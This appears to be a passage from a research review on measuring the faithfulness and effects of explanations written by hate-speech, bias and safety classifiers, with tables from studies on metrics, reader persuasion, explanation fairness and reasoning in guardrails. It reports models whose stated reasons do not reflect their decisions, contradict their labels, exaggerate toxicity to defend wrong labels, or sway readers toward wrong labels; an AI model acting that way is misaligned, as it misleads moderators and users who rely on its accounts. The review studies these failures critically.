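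| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 88.7% | 96.0% | 59.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 88.9% | 74.0% | 58.1% | 53.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 80.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 94.8% |

The two larger Gemma models were equally accurate on news, but their faithfulness differed by 22 points. Explanations of correct labels scored higher than explanations of wrong ones in six of the eight comparisons. In a typical failure, the model cited business-related concepts to explain why it had labelled an article "world".

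Neither dataset is contested the way hate speech is. To use NeuroFaith on the invented post, someone would first have to label which training texts blame a group, and annotators would disagree about that too.

### Attention heads in news-bias detectors

In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (July 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined the internals of models that detect news bias, a contested label. They used 2,762 sentences from BABE, half of them biased. They trained base and large versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa, each with and without an extra penalty for attention that didn't match the experts' highlights.

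They scored each detector on macro-F1, on how well its attention picked out the words that experts had highlighted, and on whether a small set of attention heads could reproduce its predictions. For the last of these, they blanked out the highlighted words, ran the detector on the damaged sentences, and restored the original activations in a few heads only. Let G be the average probability of "biased" for biased sentences minus the average for unbiased ones:

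retention = G with only the chosen heads restored / |G on intact sentences|

rescue = G with only the chosen heads restored − G with only those heads damaged

A retention of 1 means the chosen heads fully reproduce the gap. A positive rescue means they account for more of it than all the other heads together. The table gives results for 30 heads and reports the best AUC among three ways of scoring words by attention.

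| Detector | Macro-F1 | Match with experts (AUC) | Retention | Rescue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT base | 0.829 | 0.583 | 0.57 | 0.091 |
| BERT base, trained on highlights | 0.805 | 0.566 | 0.57 | 0.038 |
| BERT large | 0.812 | 0.621 | 0.92 | −0.001 |
| BERT large, trained on highlights | 0.809 | 0.535 | 0.41 | 0.006 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.843 | 0.687 | 0.29 | 0.035 |
| RoBERTa base, trained on highlights | 0.831 | 0.674 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
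| RoBERTa large | 0.849 | 0.620 | 0.07 | 0.019 |
| RoBERTa large, trained on highlights | 0.863 | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.035 |

Across the eight detectors, those with higher macro-F1 tended to match experts better (rank correlation 0.67) but had lower retention (−0.81). The correlation between the match with experts and retention was −0.31. The most accurate detector had the lowest retention. Training RoBERTa large on highlights improved its accuracy and its match with experts, but lowered its retention and rescue.

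Eight detectors from two families are too few to show that accuracy and retention generally conflict. The comparison also disadvantages the large models, because thirty heads are about a fifth of the heads in a base model but less than a tenth of those in a large one. The highest retention, 0.92 for BERT large, means little because the intact gap was only 0.016.

Retention doesn't test any explanation, although Chen and colleagues call it a measure of faithfulness. It shows how well a small set of heads can reproduce the predictions, and a detector that relies on hundreds of heads could still have accurate highlights. Chen and colleagues also took the probabilities from a separately trained linear probe rather than the detector's own output layer, which might explain how BERT large could have a macro-F1 of 0.812 and such a tiny gap. Because the damaged sentences contain blanks, the test still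 has some of the oddness problem of deletion tests.

### Reasons reconstructed from latent states

Some newer classifiers replace written reasoning with latent states, which are activations trained to do the same job. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) introduced LR-Guard, which labels requests to chatbots as safe or unsafe. It adds 32 special tokens to each request: eight for the case that the request is safe, eight for the case that it is unsafe, and sixteen for weighing the two. LR-Guard processes them all in one pass and then gives its label. It is about 19 times faster than the "teacher" model it learned from, which writes out its reasoning.

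If someone asks for reasons, a second set of weights turns the stored activations into text. The researchers trained these weights to reproduce what the teacher wrote about the same request. The text never feeds back into the decision, so editing it can't change the label, and the editing tests don't apply.

One annotator compared 100 reconstructions with the teacher's reasoning. The argument for "safe" kept its meaning in 89, the argument for "unsafe" in 95, and the weighing of the two in 84. All three parts kept their meaning in 72. The reconstructed weighing matched LR-Guard's own label in 85.

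Only the last figure bears on LR-Guard's faithfulness. The others measure fidelity to the teacher, which is a different model and may not have described its own decisions faithfully either. In the 15 cases where the reconstructed weighing didn't support the label, the weighing can hardly explain why the model chose that label. The arguments for the two sides reveal less, since a good argument can be made for either side of a disputed text whatever the label. The weighing should explain the decision, but it lost the teacher's meaning more often than any other part.

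Islam and colleagues tested whether the latent states affect the label by replacing them with states from another request. States from a request with the opposite label generally lowered the model's confidence in the correct label, and states from one with the same label raised it on average. The latent states therefore affect the label, but the reconstructed text may not describe them, because the second set of weights also has access to the original request and could write a plausible argument from that alone. Joint training adds to the uncertainty because it trains the latent states to store whatever helps to reproduce the teacher's text, whether or not the label depends on it.

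Faithfulness could still be clearly defined here as whether the text describes the information in the latent states that influenced the label. The swap experiment measured only the label's probability, but researchers could also reconstruct the reasons after each swap. If the label changed from "unsafe" to "safe" while the reasons still supported "unsafe", the text would be describing the request rather than the decision. If both changed together, researchers could use NeuroFaith's removal step to check whether the concepts named in the text were the ones that mattered.

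## Explanations of hate speech, toxicity and news bias: consistency and effect on readers

When competent readers can defend either label, there is no correct set of reasons to compare a model's reasons with. A researcher can still check whether the model's later outputs are consistent with the reason it gave. If a model labels the invented post hateful because the post blames a group, it should rate that reason as valid when shown it again, and should treat similar posts the same way.

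*Self-CTRL* (2026) counts a model that says it refuses requests involving discrimination as self-consistent only if it refuses such a request in a separate conversation. As with simulatability, the explanation has to predict the model's behaviour, whether or not anyone agrees with the policy it describes.

Some explanations contradict their own label, which can be detected without asking the model a second question. *SMARTER* (2025) checked toxicity explanations from Llama and T5 models for this. Llama's contradictory explanations typically described something negative or offensive in the post and then concluded that the post was normal. T5 contradicted itself less often, usually by stating a label at the start and rejecting it at the end. The researchers had told the models which label to explain, so a model may sometimes have been explaining a label it would not have chosen.

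### Human-Aligned Faithfulness

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, question a model in three stages:

1. **Justify.** The model reads a text, decides whether it is toxic and lists its reasons.
2. **Uphold the reasons.** The model reads the text again with its list and decides whether the list is enough. One prompt asks about information in the text that the list left out, and another asks about knowledge from outside the text.
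3. **Uphold the stance.** If the model called the text toxic, it now gets one reason at a time and decides whether that reason is enough. If it called the text non-toxic, the researchers remove one reason at a time, and the model decides whether the shortened list needs another.

Each question is asked in a new conversation. The ideal answers are based on informal logic, the study of everyday argument. A rational person under ideal conditions would list every reason in the first stage, so the second stage should produce no new ones. One sign of toxicity makes a text toxic, so each reason for "toxic" should be sufficient on its own. A text is non-toxic only if it has no such sign, so every reason for "non-toxic" should be necessary.

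All six measures use the model's confidence in the sentences it writes:

confidence = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

Here p is the probability the model gave each token, and w is the token's weight. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for tokens whose removal would change the meaning more. If a reason has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 and weights 0.8 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.56.

Mothilal and colleagues tested three Llama models and Ministral 8B, all from 2024, on 1,024 texts from each of five datasets. The datasets included HateXplain, comments from news sites, and texts written by language models. The table shows scores averaged over the five datasets.

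| Measure | What it scores | Ideal | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of support | Confidence in the reasons (80%) and their similarity to the text (20%) | High | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Diversity in support | Differences between the reasons, weighted by confidence | High | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Unused internal information | Confidence and novelty of reasons added later from the text | Low | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
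| Unused external information | The same for reasons from outside the text | Low | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Reason sufficiency | Whether each reason for "toxic" is enough alone | High | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Reason necessity | Whether "non-toxic" needs every reason | High | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The models wrote relevant reasons fairly confidently, but most models did not uphold those reasons. Llama 8B answered that its list was enough for about 40–60% of the texts, yet added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral 8B accepted its list only three times in the whole experiment. When asked whether more context was needed, Ministral 8B and Llama 3B often wrote that the text was toxic and gave further reasons instead of answering the question.

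Llama 70B was the exception, and stood by its list of reasons as complete for 89–98% of the texts, depending on the dataset and prompt. Its scores for unused information look poor only because they cover just the texts where it added reasons, usually less than 10% of the total.

The sufficiency score shows how the pieces combine:

reason sufficiency = v × confidence in the answer × (1 − informativeness of added reasons)

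The factor v is 1 if the model answers that the reason is enough, 0.5 if its answer is doubtful and 0.1 if it answers no. Llama 8B averaged about 0.61 on the first two factors together, but its score then fell by two fifths because it added reasons it had just called unnecessary. Necessity is scored similarly, except that a model scores higher if it answers that more reasons are needed and supplies one similar to the reason removed. Ministral 8B scored highest on necessity, largely because it answered that more reasons were needed regardless of the question.

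Llama 70B's low sufficiency score is harder to count as a failure. Suppose a model gives two reasons for calling the invented post toxic: the writer contrasts the street's past with its present, and the writer dates the change to the refugees' arrival. The reasons amount to blame only when combined. A model that accepts them together but rejects each one alone is consistent, yet it gets a lower sufficiency score. Mothilal and colleagues' rule works better for a text with two slurs, either of which would make it toxic, than for a text that only hints at blame.

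Mothilal and colleagues make clear that, despite its name, the method doesn't measure faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. They compare the model with an ideal human reasoner, not with its own computation. Strength and diversity describe how the reasons read, and the other four measures combine self-consistency with a standard for good argument. A model that worked like the keyword classifier could write the sentence about blame, support it in every conversation and score well. Failures are more informative than high scores, because a model that rejects its own reasons a moment later has given a poor account of what its label was based on. But some failures may only show that small models misunderstood an unusual question. The researchers also had no benchmark for validating the measures.

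### HateXScore

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, do include a test of the model itself. Their score is the plain average of four components, each between 0 and 1:

- **Conclusion:** 1 if the explanation states outright that the text is hateful or non-hateful.
- **Quotation faithfulness:** how much the words quoted from the post affect the model's probability of "hateful".
- **Target group:** 1 if the explanation names a group on a list of protected groups. For hateful posts, it must also connect the group to the hateful content. The default list comes from the United Nations, but a platform can substitute its own.
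- **Consistency:** 1 if a "hateful" label comes with a named group and a quotation score of at least 0.3, or if a "non-hateful" label comes with neither a named group nor an influential quotation.

To score the quotation, software finds the words that the explanation shares with the post, masks them and runs the model again:

change = |p(hateful | post) − p(hateful | post with the quoted words masked)|

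The score for a "hateful" label is the change, and the score for a "non-hateful" label is 1 minus the change. An explanation that quotes none or all of the post scores 0.

Suppose the keyword classifier and the blame classifier both explain the invented post with 'It blames "refugee families" for a decline. The text is hateful.' Masking "refugee families" lowers the probability of "hateful" from 0.90 to 0.20 for the keyword classifier and to 0.60 for the blame classifier. A third classifier gives the post the same label as annotator C.

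| Classifier | Conclusion | Quotation | Group | Consistency | HateXScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword, "It blames 'refugee families'…" | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Blame, same explanation | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Third, "It contains no insult or threat. The text is non-hateful." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The false explanation gets the highest score because masking applies the comprehensiveness test to the quoted words. It doesn't test whether the explanation's claims about those words are true.

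Annotator C's explanation scores badly because it quotes nothing and names no group, but a post can be harmless because there is nothing to quote. No explanation of a "non-hateful" label can score above 0.75, since naming a group earns the group point but loses the consistency point. On contested posts, the scoring therefore favours explanations of the "hateful" label.

Only the quotation component bears on faithfulness. Requiring an explanation to state a conclusion tests its format, and requiring it to name a listed group tests whether it follows a policy. Both requirements are sensible for a notice to a user whose post a platform has removed, but a model can meet them without describing how it chose the label. The consistency component combines the quotation result with the policy requirement.

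Hu and Lee scored seven models on about 16,000 texts from six datasets. HateXplain and HateCheck contain mostly explicit hate, Latent Hatred and HASOC contain more indirect hate, and ToxiCN and KOLD are in Chinese and Korean. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had the highest HateXScore on all six datasets. The table compares GPT-4o with Mistral 7B.

| Dataset | GPT-4o: HateXScore | GPT-4o: accuracy | Mistral 7B: HateXScore | Mistral 7B: accuracy |
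| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HateXplain | 0.88 | 77% | 0.58 | 67% |
| HateCheck | 0.90 | 92% | 0.55 | 85% |
| Latent Hatred | 0.83 | 72% | 0.57 | 40% |
| HASOC | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 | 57% |
| ToxiCN | 0.91 | 69% | 0.55 | 65% |
| KOLD | 0.94 | 74% | 0.41 | 55% |

On ToxiCN, the two models were almost equally accurate, but their explanations scored very differently. Mistral's quotations often had little effect on its label. On HateCheck, for example, it was 85% accurate, but its quotation score was only 0.16. Larger models didn't reliably get higher quotation scores either. Gemma 27B was more accurate than Gemma 9B on five of the six datasets but had the lower quotation score on five of them.

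The HASOC result is unusual because GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the seven models but the highest HateXScore. This may be because it labelled many posts non-hateful. For those posts, the quotation component gives a high score for quoting words that make no difference to the label, which is easy to do.

To validate the score, three annotators with moderation experience judged whether each of 600 GPT-4o explanations quoted relevant words that influenced the prediction. Their agreement was 0.758 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it rose to 0.783 when the researchers added the automatic score as a fourth rater. The annotators could not observe what influenced GPT-4o, so they were judging plausibility, but the result suggests that when GPT-4o quotes words that look relevant, those words usually do affect its label.

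Hu and Lee also looked at cases where a model's label contradicted the dataset's. Annotators preferred the model's label 74.8% of the time when the explanation had a HateXScore above 0.5, and the dataset's label 77.3% of the time when the score was 0.5 or less. Hu and Lee propose using high scores to find posts that the original annotators may have mislabelled. That may work, but the annotators who compared the labels saw the explanation when they judged the post, and a well-made explanation may simply have persuaded them.

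### How explanations change readers' judgements

Lee had co-written an earlier study of this risk, *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 100 tweets from HateXplain, 25 for each possible split of the three original votes between hateful and normal. They had GPT-3, now a very old model, argue both that each tweet was hateful and that it was not. They requested only the reason in some prompts and step-by-step reasoning in others. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States, with different people in each round. Three people rated each tweet in each condition, from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

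| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled normal | Tweets labelled hateful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both of these | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Why it is hateful, step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Why it is not hateful, step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step versions | 3.13 | 4.11 |

One-sided explanations moved the average by up to about half a point toward the side they argued for. For tweets labelled normal, the gap between the two plain explanations was 0.91, larger than the 0.80 gap between normal and hateful tweets when readers saw no explanation. In this experiment, GPT-3 argued for whichever side the researchers requested and made no decision of its own.

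The paper also reports that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, which needs more caution. A tweet counted as misclassified if the majority verdict of three people who had read an explanation differed from that of three people who hadn't. Small panels often disagree anyway. If two thirds of all readers would call a tweet hateful, a panel of three has a hateful majority with probability

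(2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 0.74

and two separate panels reach different verdicts 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 38% of the time, without any explanation. Half of the tweets had split the original annotators 2–1, so chance could account for a good part of the 20%. The shifts in average ratings are stronger evidence.

Wang, Hee and colleagues recommend showing both arguments, which left the averages almost unchanged. But averages could stay the same if people moved in opposite directions, and many verdicts still changed with the plain pair of explanations. The step-by-step pair did better but averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it didn't scroll down to read it all.

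*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pull in political news. The researchers recruited 124 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person labelled three short news extracts as left, centre or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and answered again. Half got a one-sentence explanation and half got three bullet points. The researchers compared all the labels with the political leaning of each article's publisher, which they treat as a convention, not the truth. GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's leaning for 49% of the 60 articles.

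| Outcome | Before the AI's answer | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 5.29 | 5.75 |
| Match with the publisher's leaning when GPT-4o matched it | 68% | 76% |
| Match with the publisher's leaning when GPT-4o did not | 26% | 18% |
| Agreement among participants (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Readers' confidence rose by almost the same amount whether GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's leaning (0.46) or not (0.45). No group reread the article without the AI's help, so some of this rise may have come from rereading alone.

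People switched their label more often after seeing a longer explanation. Those who saw three bullet points switched in 37 of 186 cases, compared with 14 of 186 for those who saw one sentence. After adjusting for differences between participants and articles, the odds of switching were 3.2 times as high with bullet points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.1). When people had first disagreed with GPT-4o, they switched to its label in 32 of 76 cases with bullet points and 10 of 68 with one sentence.

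The study doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because no participant saw a label without an explanation. GPT-4o also gave different labels with the short and long explanations for 8 of the 60 articles, though leaving those articles out barely changed the result (an odds ratio of 2.9). The rise in agreement among participants matters for dataset builders. If annotators read a model's explanation before voting, they may agree more about a disputed text, and a soft label would then record the model's influence as consensus.

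*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested the side-by-side idea on a more practical task. In the study, 450 people reported illegal posts from a simulated social media feed and chose which provision of German criminal law each post broke. One group had no AI help, one got a single suggested provision with a rationale, and one got arguments for and against several provisions. In the two groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and, by design, wrong about the other.

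When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on several sides chose the correct legal provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion made people faster when it was right, but it did not improve the reasons they wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse than those of people with no AI help. The researchers had fixed a correct legal category for each post, so the AI's errors are better defined here than in the studies of hatefulness or political leaning.

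### Explanations for different demographic groups

Persuasive explanations create another problem if some people get fuller ones than others. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 pairs of cases about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. The two cases in each pair differed only in a name or another sign of the person's gender, race, age or religion. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it.

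The clearest differences in a consistent direction were by religion and gender. Explanations for Muslim applicants contained on average 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christian applicants, and explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for racial minorities were about two words shorter than those for white people, but this difference was not statistically significant. The religion result comes from only eight templates, and Veldanda treats it as preliminary.

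Veldanda's main result, that all eight measures show highly significant disparities, is weaker than it sounds. For each pair, the study takes the absolute difference between the two explanations and tests whether the typical difference is above zero. Two explanations written from slightly different prompts will almost always differ by a few words, so the typical difference would be above zero even if a model treated every group alike. A fair comparison would also need pairs of names from the same group. The differences between models are more informative. The average gap in length was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B, although this may be partly because the length of Qwen3's explanations varies widely in general.

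One of the eight measures is meant as a stand-in for faithfulness. The same model also justifies the opposite decision about the same person, and a separate program converts both explanations into vectors:

proxy = 1 − cosine similarity(explanation, explanation of the opposite decision)

A high value means the explanation changes a lot when the decision changes. Veldanda calls the measure a heuristic and warns that it can't distinguish explanations that are equally well grounded for every group from ones that are equally generic. Instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well for everyone, cut the gap between groups on this measure by 78–95%, though the explanations may have become more generic rather than fairer. The same instructions didn't significantly reduce the gaps in length, tone or reading level.

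More fundamentally, the models in this study never made the decisions they justified, so their explanations had no decision process to describe faithfully. The proxy measures how much a justification changes with the outcome it has to defend, which any competent advocate can adjust at will.

None of the cases involved hate speech, and the method would need changing to work there. An applicant's religion should make no difference to a job application, but the group a post targets is often part of what makes the post hateful. Swapping "refugee families" for "young bankers" could therefore properly change both the label and the reasons. Researchers could more safely vary the author's name and keep the post the same.

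### What human ratings can establish

Expert ratings are still the usual way to judge a written explanation. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (*Explain the Flag*, 2026) built a system that detects and explains hate speech in English, French and Greek by combining a language model with dictionaries of derogatory terms. Eighteen people from organisations concerned with online safety and digital rights labelled 1,600 tweets and rated the system's explanations from 1 to 5 for content (relevance, completeness and correctness) and fluency (grammar and readability). The researchers measured precision by treating the annotators' majority label as correct.

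| Language and model | Precision | Content | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.92 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| English, Llama-based | 0.82 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| French, Llama-based | 0.92 | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.75 | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Greek, Llama-based | 0.82 | 3.19 | 4.04 |

Liartis and colleagues attribute much of the variation in content scores to wrong labels. They report that explanations of wrong labels got lower content ratings but were still acceptably fluent. Annotators complained that these explanations added irrelevant detail to justify the mistake and sometimes exaggerated how toxic a tweet was. Wrong labels can't explain all of the variation, because the Llama-based models had the same precision in English and Greek but their content scores differed by 0.73. Stricter Greek raters or the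 models' weaker Greek may account for the rest.

Reassuringly, the experts did not rate bad arguments highly just because they were well written. But the content question asked how well the explanation reflects why the text is hate speech, and someone who thinks a tweet is harmless can hardly give a high score for that. The rating therefore partly measures agreement with the label. The GPT-3 survey showed the same pattern, where plain arguments that a tweet was not hateful scored 3.03 for persuasiveness on tweets labelled normal and 2.33 on tweets labelled hateful. On a disputed post, a low average may mean only that most raters disagreed with the label. Asking raters for their own label first, and reporting scores separately for those who agree and disagree with the model, would help to show whether a low score reflects a weak explanation or just disagreement.

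Raters are also poor judges of how much an explanation will influence people. The arguments rated 2.33 for persuasiveness still lowered the average hatefulness rating of those tweets by 0.39. To measure influence, researchers need to compare the decisions of people who saw an explanation with those of people who didn't.

Ratings are the right way to check whether an explanation is readable, whether it contradicts its label, and whether it attributes to a post something the writer never wrote. Ratings from enough people of different backgrounds can also show whether an explanation seems fair to those it affects. Platforms therefore have good reason to collect ratings before sending explanations to users. But even if all eighteen experts gave an explanation full marks, that would not show that it describes how the classifier reached its label.

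## Whether giving reasons makes the labels more accurate

A classifier that writes reasons is often also larger, newer or better trained than a label-only classifier, so a higher score doesn't show that the reasons helped. A fair comparison keeps the base model, training texts and training schedule the same and changes only whether the model writes reasons. For example, two copies of a model can be trained, one to output labels and the other to output reasons followed by labels. Switching reasoning on and off in a single model takes less compute, but a model trained to reason first may label poorly when it has to skip the reasoning. Both comparisons are easiest to interpret when the test texts resemble the training texts, because unfamiliar topics introduce other problems.

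### LeanGuard

For a study of moderation filters published in June 2026, Na trained separate model copies on 127,465 examples from GuardReasoner, an earlier filter that generates reasoning before it labels. Each example had written reasoning and labels for harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. Na trained each copy for one pass through the data and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table gives the F1 for the "harmful" or "refusal" label, averaged over the three tasks.

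| Base model | Parameters | Reasons, then labels | Labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT, an encoder | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The two Llama scores differ by 0.07, well within the variation between seeds. Reasoning lowered T5's score by 7.05 points. Na suggests this is because T5 learns to predict the label after reference reasoning, but at run time must predict it after its own reasoning, which may contain mistakes. The encoder, which Na released as LeanGuard, beat both other models. Because it has a different design and newer pre-training, its score shows only that a small label-only classifier can be good enough.

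The released version of GuardReasoner, built on the same Llama model, scored 82.05, which is 0.63 more than the label-only copy, but it had also gone through a further stage of training. Na extends the conclusion to models with 3 billion parameters, but the evidence there is weaker because Na compares the larger GuardReasoner (82.50) with the encoder and not with a label-only copy of the same model. The controlled result therefore comes from one small Llama model and an even smaller T5. Larger models write better reasoning and might gain more from it.

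Na also argues that reasoning doesn't protect a filter against mislabelled training data. LeanGuard lost only about 0.8 points for every 10% of the training labels that Na corrupted at random. However, Na ran this test only on label-only models. Random corruption also doesn't represent contested labels well, because they cluster on the same kinds of post.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) similarly reports that moderation filters with reasoning do not consistently outperform filters without it. That paper's filter, ARBITER, was the teacher for LR-Guard, which replaces written reasoning with latent states. Islam and colleagues found that LR-Guard had a higher F1 than ARBITER in two of three tests on familiar data. This shows that a filter can do without written reasoning at run time, but reasons may still be useful in training, since LR-Guard learned from ARBITER's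 reasoning.

### Does the reasoning come after the decision?

Na offers an argument for why reasoning might not help. Let X be the text, Y the correct label and R the reasoning. The model writes R from X alone, so

I(Y; R | X) = 0

The left-hand side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the correct label to someone who already has the text. It is zero because the reasoning contains no evidence from outside the text.

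The equation is correct but shows little about whether giving reasons improves accuracy, because it applies equally to long multiplication. The two numbers in 347 × 86 determine every written step, yet most people need to write the steps down to get the answer. Written reasoning similarly gives a model extra steps of computation, each building on the last, whereas a label-only model has to finish within a fixed number of layers. Na accepts this and expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply, such as one with exceptions for quotation and for criticism of a government.

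Na's case therefore depends on measuring how often reasoning changes the label the model would have given before reasoning. If this happens on at most a share ε of inputs, reasoning can correct the label on at most that share. Na puts ε at 5.08%, the share of labels that changed when the model wrote its reasoning again. But that test compares labels given after different samples of reasoning, so it would miss any mistake that the reasoning corrected every time.

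Even if the 5.08% figure is accurate, it isn't negligible. If 15% of the first labels were wrong and every change was a correction, reasoning would fix about a third of the errors.

Na's second measurement uses a linear probe trained on activations at the point where the model gives its label and applied to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's average probability of "harmful" was about 0.67 near the start and 0.67 at the end. Na concludes that the model had fixed its label before it wrote the reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the average would also stay flat if one text rose from 0.44 to 0.90 while another fell from 0.90 to 0.44. The first reading was also taken after the reasoning had begun.

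The matching Llama scores are good evidence that reasoning didn't improve that model's labels overall. They are consistent with Na's view that the reasoning comes after the decision, but the scores could also match if reasoning introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

Reasoning can change many labels in other models. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3 8B to label texts as safe or unsafe with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of those and introduced 63 new false alarms.

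### Accuracy and false alarms

Chegini and colleagues were mainly concerned with how well filters work when they are allowed very few false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a filter flags. Most filters give each text a score, and a platform can lower its false-positive rate by raising the score a text needs to be flagged. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of harmful texts the filter still catches when that threshold is high enough to bring the rate down to 1%. On a platform with a million harmless posts a day, a 1% rate still means 10,000 wrongly flagged posts a day.

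The table covers nine tests of safety classification, averaged by size. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe" after any reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% with reasoning | Recall at 1% without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 33.5% |
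| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for every model except Llama 3 8B and lowered recall at the strict threshold for all six. It removed many of Llama 3 8B's false alarms without raising its accuracy, so the model presumably missed more unsafe texts.

The largest gain in accuracy, 11 points for Llama 3 1B, overstates how much reasoning helped. The model's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.73 with reasoning, so it was better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones without it. Its threshold without reasoning was badly placed, and a developer could probably have raised its accuracy by moving the threshold.

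The fine-tuned model was trained on GuardReasoner's data, like Na's models, but here reasoning raised accuracy by 3.7 points. This may be because Na trained one copy specifically to give labels alone, while Chegini and colleagues trained only on examples with reasoning and then switched the reasoning off. Fine-tuning lowered their model's accuracy without reasoning by 3.1 points, so the comparison probably overstates how much reasoning improves accuracy. The model still had better recall without reasoning, which is more striking given that drop.

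One explanation for the fall in recall is that reasoning makes the fine-tuned model's scores more extreme. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. Without reasoning, more of them were between 0.3 and 0.7. In one case, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Chegini and colleagues also found a rise on average across false positives, although some rise was inevitable because they had selected texts that the model ended up flagging.

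Contested posts should be especially prone to this. Suppose that without reasoning, a classifier gives the invented post a 0.67 probability of being hateful and gives a post full of slurs 0.97. A threshold of 0.90 flags only the post full of slurs. If the classifier first writes annotator A's argument about blame, it may give the invented post 0.99 as well, and then no threshold can reliably separate the two posts.

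Na found an even larger gap. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 44.8% for LeanGuard and 10.1% for the reasoning filter. But this compares an encoder with a generative model, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reasoning. The *Reasoning's Razor* results are better evidence because each comparison uses a single model.

Averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning recovers much of the loss. For Qwen2.5 32B, the average reached 82.2% accuracy and 33.0% recall. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works badly. With reasoning switched off, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a recall of 10.0% using its stated confidence, compared with 30.6% using the probability of the label.

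The effect isn't universal. When QwQ-32B checked whether answers to questions about Covid research followed from the supplied text, recall at the strict threshold was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. The model already raised few false alarms on that task (2.4%), and the task has answers that can be checked, unlike contested labels.

### Subjective judgements at Netflix

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tested reasoning on judgements Netflix needs for its recommendation system. The models answered yes or no to four questions: whether a user's query was sensitive, whether a generated reply was sensitive, whether the reply's text answered the query well, and whether the recommended title answered it well. Staff guidelines define each question, and human labels served as the correct answers. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over five runs.

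| Task | Proprietary model: label only | With reasons | Mistral 7B: label only | With reasons | Qwen2.5 7B: label only | With reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive query | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| Sensitive reply | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.561 | 0.520 |
| Quality of text | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.458 | 0.512 |
| Quality of title | 0.513 | 0.520 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.544 | 0.539 |

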